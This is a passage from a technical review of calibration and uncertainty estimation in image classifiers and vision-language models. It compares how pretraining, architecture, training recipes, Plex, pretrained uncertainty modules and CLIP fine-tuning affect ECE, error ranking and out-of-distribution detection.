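The BiT comparison bears fairly directly on the value of foundation models, because a BiT model both pretrained and fine-tuned on ImageNet has seen only the target task's images and is in effect a task-specific model. Adding nearly 300 million other images barely changed its calibration. In 2019, by contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining at least halved calibration error. Their target datasets had at most 100,000 images, their pretrained networks spent far less time training on the target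 task, and their main results did not use temperature scaling. Any of these could explain the disagreement. Pretraining may well matter less for calibration when the task already supplies 1.3 million labelled images.

The measure was also not very sensitive. With 400 predictions in each bin, sampling noise would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 1%. The small BiT model's 1.85% is not far above that, so a modest real improvement would be hard to see. Sampling noise also affected the 2019 results. The choice of bins matters too. Minderer and colleagues found that their more accurate BiT models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

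### A slower decline under shift

Error rates and ECE both rose with the strength of the ImageNet-C distortions, as Ovadia and colleagues had found for earlier networks. ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, with or without temperature scaling. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images, but in most families they were better calibrated on strongly distorted images.

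Minderer and colleagues found that the models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also the best on the naturally shifted test sets. This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that good calibration on clean data did not usually carry over to shifted data, because they compared ways of correcting or training one kind of network, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared different kinds. A fitted temperature can fail on new data even if some networks hold up better than others. The tests of BiT's pretraining data used ordinary ImageNet images, so they don't show whether more data would have slowed the decline in calibration under shift.

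For a user who can set uncertain predictions aside for a fixed penalty, accuracy mattered more than these differences in ECE. The largest BiT model's error rate was 8 points lower than the smallest's, though its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The largest model had the lower overall penalty when users set aside up to 70% of predictions, whichever fixed penalty the team tried.

### Different calibration after the same pretraining data

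*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) soon cast doubt on the architectural explanation. It compared convolutional networks and transformers that had all been pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. These included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that adopts many design and training choices from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that processes the image in shifting windows. The ECE figures below do not use temperature scaling.

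| Model | Type | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 78.2% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 86.3% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4% | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

A convolutional network was better calibrated than both Swin transformers on ordinary images and better calibrated than ViT on ImageNet-A, so whether a network uses convolutions evidently does not determine its calibration. The pretraining dataset does not determine it either, because ECE ranged from 1.8% to 9.4% even though every row used the same dataset. Swin's ECE barely changed on much harder images. Swin may have been underconfident on the easy images, in which case the usual drift towards overconfidence would have cancelled part of the error,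 but this can't be confirmed from ECE because it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

Even a change in image preprocessing lowered the ECE of BiT-R101x3 on ImageNet from 7.6% to 3.8% and raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 84.2%. Pinto and colleagues concluded that these models differ in too many interacting design choices for anyone to credit a single one.

### Error ranking and selective accuracy in 523 classifiers

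Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, evaluated a much larger sample of 523 models from two public model libraries. They measured ECE with 15 bins, error ranking with AUROC, and selective accuracy. For selective accuracy, the user sets a target accuracy, such as 99%, and finds the largest share of most-confident predictions that the model can keep while meeting it.

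One ViT reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it was most confident, and 95% accuracy on the most confident 80%. No model outside the ViT family reached 99% accuracy on more than 30% of images. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a highly accurate convolutional network, could not reach even 95% on any share of images, because some of its most confident predictions were wrong. It had the worst AUROC of all 523 models, about 77 out of 100, while the best ViT scored 88.5. Both models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

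Models that ranked errors better were often not better calibrated. Across all models, a higher AUROC tended to go with a lower ECE, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.44). Among 28 models of one transformer family, XCiT, the relation reversed, and a higher AUROC went with a higher ECE.

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that, by their account, had the same architecture and training except for one method. Distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities, improved both AUROC and ECE more than any other training method they examined, including pretraining on ImageNet-21k. It often helped even when the teacher had poor AUROC and ECE. Pretraining alone improved ECE slightly and made AUROC worse. However, the comparison did not fully separate distillation from pretraining, because the distillation group included a method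 that applies distillation during ImageNet-21k pretraining. The result shows that distillation added something that a larger labelled dataset alone did not, but not that users must choose between the two.

Temperature scaling usually improved error ranking too, and by more than one might expect, given that it never changes a predicted label. The ranking can improve because dividing the scores by $T$ sometimes changes which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose the top class leads a single serious rival by 0.5 on one image and leads nine equal rivals by 2 on another. At $T=1$ the two confidences are 0.62 and 0.45, but at $T=0.5$ they are 0.73 and 0.86, which reverses their order. Models that had been underconfident, with a fitted temperature below 1, tended to gain most.

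Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, took this further with 84 ImageNet classifiers. They centred each image's scores $\mathbf{z}$ on their mean $\mu$, divided them by their overall size, and used the largest result as the confidence:

$$\text{confidence}=\max_k \frac{z_k-\mu}{\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mu\rVert_p}.$$

The exponent $p$ controls how much the largest scores dominate the divisor, and the researchers tuned it on held-out images. After this change, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached 98% accuracy on 55% of images, close to the 62% that the best-ranking ViT achieved before any correction. The method helped 58 of the 84 models, and afterwards a model's selective performance followed its accuracy almost perfectly.

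Much of the difference in error ranking between published models thus came from how their scores were converted into a confidence value, which a user could fix without retraining. The fix does not produce calibrated probabilities, and Cattelan and Silva found that the probability version of their method sometimes made calibration worse. They suspect the faulty rankings came from underconfidence caused by training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and mixup, which blends two images and their labels.

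### What the better ViTs had in common

In a 2022 version of their survey, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, Galil and colleagues attributed ViTs' strong uncertainty estimation to the architecture itself. By 2023 they had tested more ViTs and found that only some stood out. Three of the seven training recipes they compared produced these outstanding models. One of the three used SAM, an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss.

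| Training recipe | ImageNet-21k pretraining | Batch size | Dropout | CutMix | Outstanding results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | Yes | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| ViT with tuned augmentation | Yes | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| ViT with SAM | No | 4,096 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeiT | No | 1,024 | No | Yes | No |
| DeiT III | No | 2,048 | No | Yes | No |
| DeiT III, pretrained | Yes | 2,048 | No | Yes | No |
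| Torchvision | No | 512 | No | Yes | No |

Pretraining does not distinguish the successful recipes from the unsuccessful ones, since one successful recipe omitted it and one unsuccessful recipe used it. A far larger pretraining dataset did not help either. Plex L, a ViT-based model pretrained on 4 billion images, had an AUROC of 87.7, lower than that of 18 ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Galil and colleagues also ruled out the choice of optimiser. Their only remaining explanation was the batch size (the number of images in each training step), but they doubted that it could have such a large effect.

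Dropout or CutMix could also explain why some recipes in Galil and colleagues' comparison succeeded and others did not. All the successful recipes used dropout and none of the others did. All the unsuccessful ones used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Galil and colleagues set advanced augmentation aside because the best ViTs did not need it, but that only rules it out as the cause of the good results. CutMix could still have harmed the other ViTs, which would fit Cattelan and Silva's suspicion about softened labels. Seven recipes are too few to separate the effects of dropout, CutMix and batch size.

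### Why a survey cannot isolate pretraining

Any conclusion about pretraining from published models is confounded because the models also differ in architecture, size, image resolution, augmentation and training length. These differences tend to occur together, since a team with a new architecture often also has a larger dataset and a newer training recipe. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) warns that even the variety of architectures in its own, more recent pool of models does not separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, scale or resolution. Adding more models does not help if the same features keep occurring together. The 523 models are also not independent pieces of evidence, since 50 of them were EfficientNets and 33 were ResNets.

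Minderer and colleagues went further than a plain survey by varying the pretraining themselves, but only for BiT. All the ViT and MLP-Mixer models in their study were pretrained on large labelled datasets, so they could not tell whether pretraining matters more for the calibration of ViTs than of BiTs. The 2022 version of the Galil survey contains a hint that it might. ViTs trained with SAM and no pretraining ranked their errors very well but had only average ECE, and the team suggested that pretraining or augmentation might explain why other ViTs were so well calibrated. When the team played down pretraining in 2023, they relied mostly on error ranking, so they did not rule out that it improves the calibration of ViTs.

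The conclusion can also depend on the measure. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) surveyed 1,115 ImageNet models, letting them give a broader class when unsure, such as "dog" instead of a breed. Pretraining on larger versions of ImageNet improved the trade-off between errors and coverage, by up to 40% for some models, and CLIP models did better still. These results are more favourable to pretraining than those of the 2023 survey, but this kind of measure also improves with accuracy, which pretraining usually raises.

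Comparisons of matched pairs come closest to isolating the effect of pretraining, but the matching was imperfect. For eight pairs of DeiT III models, Galil and colleagues report that pretraining improved AUROC by 0.16 points and ECE by 0.01, and they call both gains slight. If the ECE figure is on the 0-to-1 scale they use elsewhere, the gain is one percentage point, which is not small next to the 0.54% ECE of their best-calibrated ViT. Their list of settings shows that the pretrained versions also used label smoothing, a different loss function and a different way of cropping the training images, and did not use mixup or repeated augmentation, although they describe the pairs as identical apart from pretraining. Label smoothing and mixup both alter the labels that a network learns from, so either could have changed the models' confidence independently of pretraining.

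## Pretraining designed to give reliable uncertainty: Plex and pretrained uncertainty modules

Most of the classifiers in these surveys came from teams that had worked mainly on accuracy, so good calibration was largely a by-product. Two projects made reliable uncertainty a goal of the pretrained model. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changed parts of a vision transformer before pretraining and fine-tuning it. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) left the transformer unchanged and trained a small extra module to score how prone the model is to error on each image.

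Both projects draw on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image or its label. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) gives the example of an unclear photograph of a penguin that could also be a seal or a beaver. More training would not help, because the picture does not show which animal it is. Such images are common, and by a count that Kirchhof cites, people disagree about the class of 29.9% of ImageNet images. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A model that has never seen a penguin should have low confidence even on a sharp photograph of one, and training on penguins would remove this uncertainty. A softmax confidence is a single number, so it does not show which source made it low.

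### What Plex adds to a vision transformer

Plex has three image models, with about 22, 87 and 325 million parameters. The paper's headline figure of 1 billion parameters refers to a language version with about 880 million. Its headline figure of 4 billion pretraining images comes from a single accuracy test. With ten labelled ImageNet images per class, a model pretrained on 4 billion images from Google's JFT collection reached 74.6%, against 73.0% for one pretrained on 300 million. The calibration results probably come from models pretrained on the smaller set, since the paper describes JFT as about ten times the size of ImageNet-21k. If so, Galil and colleagues overstated how much data the Plex model in their survey was pretrained on.

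The first addition is BatchEnsemble, a cheap imitation of an ensemble. Ordinary ensembles train several complete networks. BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix $W_0$ per layer and gives each member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale the layer's outputs and inputs:

$$W_i = W_0 \circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, three separate copies need 12.6 million weights. BatchEnsemble needs 4.2 million plus about 15,000. All members run in one pass, and their disagreement is meant to reflect epistemic uncertainty. Plex uses the method only in the last two blocks of the network.

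Plex's other addition replaces the ordinary last layer, which gives each class one score, with a "heteroscedastic" layer that predicts a Gaussian distribution over the scores. The spread of this distribution depends on the image. Averaging the softmax over draws from the distribution spreads the probability across plausible labels, so this layer targets aleatoric uncertainty. Tran and colleagues also tried a Gaussian-process last layer, whose uncertainty grows as an image's features move away from those of the training images. The heteroscedastic layer ranked better on images, and they kept the Gaussian process only in the language model.

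Only BatchEnsemble has to be present during pretraining. On ImageNet, it worked better when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning than in fine-tuning alone. The last-layer methods gave about the same benefit when added only for fine-tuning, so anyone with an ordinary pretrained model could use them.

### Separating data, size and added components

The team tested these models on ten types of task in three areas: uncertainty, which includes calibration and unknown-object detection; robust generalisation, which covers predictions under shift; and adaptation, which covers learning from few labels. The comparisons below are between Plex and a transformer without the two additions.

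Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ECE was mostly below 2.5%, and Plex's was roughly half the plain model's. On six further test sets, Plex's ECE was about 3 percentage points lower than the plain model's, whether both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k or JFT. Two of those six sets are ordinary test images with new human labels, so the average does not measure distribution shift alone. Larger models also had lower ECE, and models pretrained on JFT had consistently lower ECE than those pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

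That last result is more favourable to large pretraining sets than the BiT experiment, in which 300 million images barely changed ECE. The two are compatible because the BiT figures were measured after temperature scaling and the Plex figures before any correction, so the JFT models may just have had better-scaled scores. The benefit also depended on fine-tuning. When the team froze the encoders and fitted a linear classifier to a few labelled examples from each of nine datasets, the pretraining set made no significant difference to calibration. Across the models, low pretraining loss was associated with good results on most tasks, but its association with low ECE or good error ranking was much weaker.

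Unknown-object detection followed pretraining performance closely, with a correlation of 0.99. The table gives the AUROC with the largest softmax probability as the score.

| Model | Pretraining data | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unknown | ImageNet known, Places365 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plex, small | JFT | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| Plex, base | JFT | 90.6 | 80.1 |
| Plex, large | JFT | 95.4 | 83.1 |
| Plex, large | ImageNet-21k | 93.4 | 84.2 |
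| Plain, large | JFT | 92.9 | 82.8 |
| Plain, large | ImageNet-21k | 92.4 | 83.8 |

Model size mattered most, with the large version scoring 9.0 and 5.8 points higher than the small one. With JFT pretraining, Plex's additions raised the score by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.3 on ImageNet. Moving from ImageNet-21k to the much larger JFT raised the CIFAR-100 score slightly and lowered the ImageNet score by about a point. Most of the 2.5-point gain doesn't need special pretraining, since a plain pretrained model with the heteroscedastic layer added in fine-tuning reached 94.8.

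For the large models on CIFAR-100, changing the detection score helped more than Plex's additions or the larger pretraining set did. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $z$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_k$, allowing for how the features normally vary (their covariance $\Sigma$):

$$\text{MD}(z)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

With this score, the plain JFT model reached 98.2 and Plex 98.4. The plain model's features evidently already contained much of the information needed to spot unfamiliar classes, but the softmax did not preserve it.

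### Retinal images: a comparison with training from scratch

None of these results includes a model trained only on the target task. In a few other tests, the Plex study compares its models with ones that had no large-scale pretraining, but most of these tests report only accuracy. Its tests on diabetic eye disease are more informative because they also report NLL. The training images came from the United States and the shifted test images from India, where the cameras and patients were different. Tran and colleagues compared their models with the best published results for a 50-layer residual network trained from scratch with various uncertainty methods.

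| Model | Accuracy, US | NLL, US | Accuracy, India | NLL, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ensemble | 91.6% | 0.25 | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| From scratch, single | 90.9% | 0.29 | 86.8% | 1.07 |
| Plain pretrained, ImageNet-21k | 89.8% | 0.32 | 87.2% | 0.59 |
| Plain pretrained, JFT | 88.7% | 0.30 | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| Plex, ImageNet-21k | 89.8% | 0.28 | 88.4% | 0.44 |
| Plex, JFT | 90.0% | 0.28 | 88.8% | 0.45 |

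On the American images, pretraining did not improve accuracy, and the ensemble trained from scratch had the best NLL. On the Indian images, the pretrained models had much lower NLL. Accuracy cannot explain this, because the plain JFT model was less accurate than the single network trained from scratch, yet had less than half its NLL. The network trained from scratch must have been far more confident in its wrong predictions.

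This is some of the better evidence that pretraining helps under shift, but it comes from an unmatched comparison between an older convolutional design and a much larger transformer with a different training recipe. A few very confident errors can also dominate NLL. The pretrained models' confidence was not fully trustworthy either. Discarding the most uncertain Indian images raised accuracy at first, but discarding more beyond a certain point lowered it, which means some of the most confident diagnoses were wrong.

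### Later work on cheap ensembles

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri et al., 2026) questions the value of BatchEnsemble, the one component that Plex builds into pretraining. The study trained 18-layer residual networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, ECE was 3.4% for a single network, 3.2% for BatchEnsemble and 0.7% for a true ensemble. On the most strongly distorted images, it was 32.3%, 30.8% and 20.6%, respectively. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed. If the same happens in Plex, BatchEnsemble's benefit comes from something other than disagreement among members. However, Zamyatin and colleagues did not test large or pretrained transformers, and they attribute their weaker results for BatchEnsemble largely to the small scale of their networks.

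Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, build the ensemble after pretraining instead. Their method factors each pretrained weight matrix into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ (unrelated to the covariance above) holds their strengths. It freezes the directions and, for each member $m$, trains separate strengths $\Sigma^{(m)}$, bias terms and a classification head. On models that include DINOv2, they report performance comparable to a full ensemble, with better calibration than a single model and less than 1% more parameters. Like Plex, the method aims to make ensembling efficient for large models, but it does not change pretraining.

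### A module that predicts its own model's errors

The module of Kirchhof and colleagues grew out of loss prediction, an earlier method in which a small network $u$ reads the encoder's features $e(x)$ and estimates how large the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ will be on image $x$. The whole system learned together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\bigl(u(e(x))-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\bigr)^2,$$

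where the second term treats $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ as a fixed target. Both terms still changed the encoder, and they pulled it in conflicting directions. As training went on, the features became worse for classification, so the existing implementation had to stop early, after about 12 passes over the data.

Kirchhof and colleagues removed the conflict by blocking the module's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The module then learns from the features without altering them, so accuracy cannot suffer. Because the encoder no longer changes, the team could compute all the features once and store them. Training a module for a large ViT on ImageNet-21k took under two and a half hours on one GPU, whereas the old implementation would have needed 18 days.

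They also replaced the squared error with a ranking loss. For two images $a$ and $b$, where the classifier's loss is higher on $a$, the module minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-(u_a-u_b)\bigr),\qquad m=0.1.$$

(The paper's formula has the difference with the opposite sign, but its description matches this version.) If $u_a$ is 0.50 and $u_b$ is 0.45, the loss is 0.05, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1. The module therefore learns only a ranking, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of error. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that their scores are uncalibrated, because nobody can calibrate for a task that is unknown during pretraining. Users who need probabilities have to fit them with labelled data from their task, so the method helps rank errors but does not solve the calibration problem.

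### Transfer to new datasets

The pretrained classifier's answers cannot be marked right or wrong on a new dataset with different classes, so the uncertainty scores were evaluated with a measure called R-AUROC. Each image is matched to the nearest other image in feature space, and the match counts as correct if both belong to the same class. R-AUROC is the chance that a wrongly matched image has a higher uncertainty score than a correctly matched one.

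The module beat chance on 11 of 12 datasets it had not seen in training. The table shows results on some of these datasets for the module and for a simple alternative, the entropy of the original classifier's probabilities over the ImageNet-21k classes.

| Dataset | Pretrained module | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (pretraining data) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 (everyday objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
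| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| House numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |

Averaged over all 12 new datasets, the module scores 0.652 and the classifier's entropy scores 0.648, so the special training barely improved the ranking. The module's practical advantage is that it is small, while the classifier's last layer alone has 17 million parameters. Both scores work best on datasets that resemble ImageNet-21k.

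Even a modest uncertainty ranking can be useful. On Oxford Pets, the nearest match showed the wrong breed for 22.8% of query images. Refusing the most uncertain 10% of queries lowered this to 19.6%, and also removing the most uncertain 10% of images from the searchable collection lowered it further to 16.3%.

### Ambiguous images score high, unfamiliar ones do not

Kirchhof and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the module measures aleatoric uncertainty. The module separated ImageNet photographs that annotators found ambiguous from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.701. Its scores rose as the team blurred images, covered parts of them, zoomed in or added noise. The scores were no higher on unseen datasets than on the pretraining data (AUROC of 0.503).

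The blurring test is limited because heavy blurring makes a photograph both harder to interpret and unlike anything in the training data. Comparing familiar and unseen datasets separates these two effects, but it is a mild test of unfamiliarity because ImageNet-21k includes many objects similar to the birds, cars and online-shop products in the unseen images.

The module is deliberately designed not to respond to unfamiliar data. If it gave every image from a new dataset a high score, users could not tell the clear images from the ambiguous ones. But this design makes the module unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It can give a low uncertainty score to a sharp, well-lit photograph of an object the model has never encountered, and a handover scheme that relied on this score alone would leave the decision to the software. Such a scheme would need a separate check for unfamiliarity,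 such as the Mahalanobis distance.

*On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Kirchhof's ImageNet uncertainty modules on satellite and aerial photographs. The modules' scores ranked errors worse than random scores would have, even though the ImageNet encoders' features transferred about as well as those of encoders trained on such images. The failure was therefore in the uncertainty modules, and it was not visible in their scores.

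Modules that Kondylatos and colleagues trained on aerial or satellite images did transfer, including from French land-cover maps to tree species in Chile and New Zealand. They also gave higher uncertainty scores to images spoiled by cloud and snow. For segmentation, the team applied the module to each image patch separately, which produced plausible uncertainty maps that did not always match the actual errors. Transfer worked best when a pixel covered a similar area of ground in both datasets.

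In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to models like CLIP and argued that a module given only the image lacks essential information. A photograph of a white sled dog is easy to classify if the choices are "dog" and "cat" but hard if they are "American Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky". Their module therefore also takes the candidate class descriptions as input, and it learns to predict whether the model's answer is wrong instead of how large the loss will be.

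## CLIP and other vision-language models

Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on the target task, so its calibration comes from pretraining alone. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how well calibrated it is, partly because they tested models pretrained on different data.

### Where CLIP's probabilities come from

CLIP compares the image with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The cosine similarity $s_k$ measures how closely the image's features point in the same direction as those of the description of class $k$. CLIP then divides the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ and applies the softmax:

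$$p_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

The usual value of $\tau$ is 0.01, so dividing by $\tau$ multiplies every similarity by 100. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.27 with "dog", 0.25 with "cat" and 0.18 with "car". CLIP's confidence in "dog" is then 0.88, but without the division by $\tau$ it would be only 0.35. If the user adds "wolf" to the list, with a similarity of 0.26, the confidence in "dog" falls to 0.67.

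CLIP learned the temperature $\tau$ during pretraining, when its task was to pick the true caption for an image from all the captions in a batch. That task does not tune $\tau$ for choosing among ten or a thousand class names, so there is no particular reason to expect calibrated class probabilities.

### Good calibration with some pretraining data but not with others

In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* described zero-shot CLIP as well calibrated for its accuracy, and Galil and colleagues later listed CLIP among the models that tended to do well on every aspect of uncertainty. But *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) concluded that zero-shot CLIP was miscalibrated. They tested nine CLIP models, four of which appear below. LAION is a public collection of image-caption pairs from the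 web, and YFCC15M and CC12M are much smaller collections. Each ECE is an average over three target datasets.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature fitted on ImageNet | ECE, temperature fitted on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M, 15 million pairs | 26.7% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
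| ResNet-50 | CC12M, 12 million pairs | 26.6% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

The disagreement is partly over what counts as well calibrated. The 2021 survey compared CLIP with other models of similar accuracy, while Levine and colleagues asked whether a correction could still improve its calibration. An ECE of 3% to 7% is no worse than that of most of the networks Guo and colleagues tested in 2017. The two models with an ECE of nearly 27% are much worse calibrated. Both had a small pretraining set and an older encoder, and either could be responsible.

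None of the nine models was OpenAI's original CLIP. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, point out that the favourable 2021 result came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's image-caption pairs. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers, some trained only on ImageNet and others pretrained on more data, and found that CLIP was not consistently better calibrated. Models trained on OpenAI's pairs formed a separate cluster from those trained on LAION, and models trained on different amounts of LAION data could have similar accuracy but different calibration. The models trained on a LAION subset of 80 million pairs were much worse calibrated than classifiers trained on ImageNet alone.

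The same team later published figures for individual models in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024). All the models below use the ViT-B/16 encoder. The figures are averages over several ImageNet test sets, most of them shifted, and the temperature was set using ordinary ImageNet images.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature-scaled |
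|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 59% | 5% | 6% |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 61% | 13% | 5% |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 64% | 13% | 5% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million filtered pairs | 67% | 9% | 8% |
| DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 70% | 12% | 7% |
| CommonPool-L, unfiltered | 43% | 6% | 7% |
| CommonPool-L, filtered by a CLIP model | 53% | 11% | 7% |

The first two rows largely settle the dispute. The two models have the same encoder, the same number of image-text pairs and nearly the same accuracy, yet one has an ECE of 5% and the other 13%. Temperature scaling removes this difference, so it came from the overall scale of the scores. The most likely cause is the source of the pairs, although different teams trained the two models and their training settings may also have differed.

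Training on five times as much LAION data did not change this encoder's uncorrected ECE, but it lowered that of the larger ViT-L/14 from 17% to 11%. Filtering out poor image-caption pairs made CLIP more accurate but did not reliably improve its calibration. The wording of the class descriptions made little difference. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had an ECE of 5% with either a single description per class or a set of 80.

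### A temperature from a few dozen images

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 35 vision-language models, including several trained with a different objective from CLIP's. Before temperature scaling, some ImageNet classifiers had lower ECE than the vision-language models. The team then fitted each model's temperature on half of the ordinary ImageNet validation images and tested the model on the other half and on shifted sets, including drawings and sketches. The average ECE of the vision-language models fell to 5%, while that of the ImageNet classifiers rose to 15%.

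The rise presumably comes from the shifted images. Many of the ImageNet classifiers were probably underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the fitted temperature would have raised their confidence. Raising confidence is the wrong correction for harder images, where they make more mistakes.

The comparison also favours zero-shot models. Sketches are unlike anything in the ImageNet training set, but web collections contain plenty of them with captions, so a distribution shift for an ImageNet classifier may not be one for CLIP. The result is still useful to anyone deploying one of these models on sketches, but it doesn't show that CLIP would stay well calibrated on images unlike its own pretraining data.

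Fitting the temperature took only 40 to 50 labelled images before ECE levelled off, even for ImageNet, where most of the 1,000 classes then had no example. This is plausible because the method fits only one number. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 also substantially reduced ECE on ImageNet drawings, so the images did not need to show the target classes.

Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature using only generated images. They had GPT-3 write descriptions of each class and made one picture per class with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Across four sets of classes, the average ECE on ImageNet sketches fell from 17% to 7%.

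However, a temperature fitted on another dataset does not work as well as one fitted on the target data. Levine and colleagues found that using the ImageNet temperature left every model with about two to four times the ECE it would have had with a temperature fitted on the target data. The method also does not work for every vision-language model. Among the models with different training methods that Tu and colleagues evaluated, ViTamin-L was the most accurate, at 79%, but its ECE was 21% before temperature scaling and still 17% afterwards.

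### Detecting classes that are not on the list

For a zero-shot model, an unknown object is one whose class is missing from the user's list of descriptions. Tu and colleagues tested how well CLIP models detect such objects, using ImageNet's classes as the list and five other image sets as the unknown objects. Among models trained on data from the same source, the more accurate ones were also better at detection. At equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's image-text pairs beat those trained on LAION on three of the five sets.

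Better detection did not mean better calibration. Among the ViT-B/16 models in the later evaluation, detection AUROC was 0.73 for unfiltered CommonPool-L, which had one of the lowest uncorrected ECEs, and 0.88 for DFN, which had one of the highest. ViTamin-L, with its ECE of 21%, reached 0.89.

### Fine-tuning raises accuracy and damages calibration under shift

Zero-shot CLIP is often less accurate than a model trained for the task, so many users fine-tune it. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP more accurate but raised its ECE on every test set. (They wrote "lower" in the corresponding sentence of their earlier paper, apparently by mistake, since they call the result a trade-off there.) After temperature scaling, zero-shot models were better calibrated than both fine-tuned CLIP models and ordinary ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy.

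*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much fine-tuning harms the calibration of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned the model on ImageNet for ten epochs with several methods, then tested it on ordinary images and on five distribution-shifted datasets. LP-FT trains a linear layer on the frozen encoder before fine-tuning everything. FLYP keeps the image-text matching loss from pretraining, and Lipsum-FT adds a penalty based on the relation between image and text features. CaRot is their own method.

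| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 5.7% | 58.4% | 7.4% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5% | 8.8% | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 5.1% | 59.9% | 14.7% |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 6.4% | 59.4% | 18.4% |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 3.8% | 61.0% | 9.1% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 4.7% | 62.6% | 7.9% |

Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary images by 13 points and made calibration on them slightly worse. On shifted images, it hardly changed accuracy but tripled the ECE, which a user who tested only on ordinary images would not see.

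Memorisation is one possible explanation, and it may also account for the 2019 results of Hendrycks and colleagues. Zero-shot CLIP has never trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so part of its advantage may come from the lack of task training, and fine-tuning would remove that part. Oh and colleagues did not test this directly.

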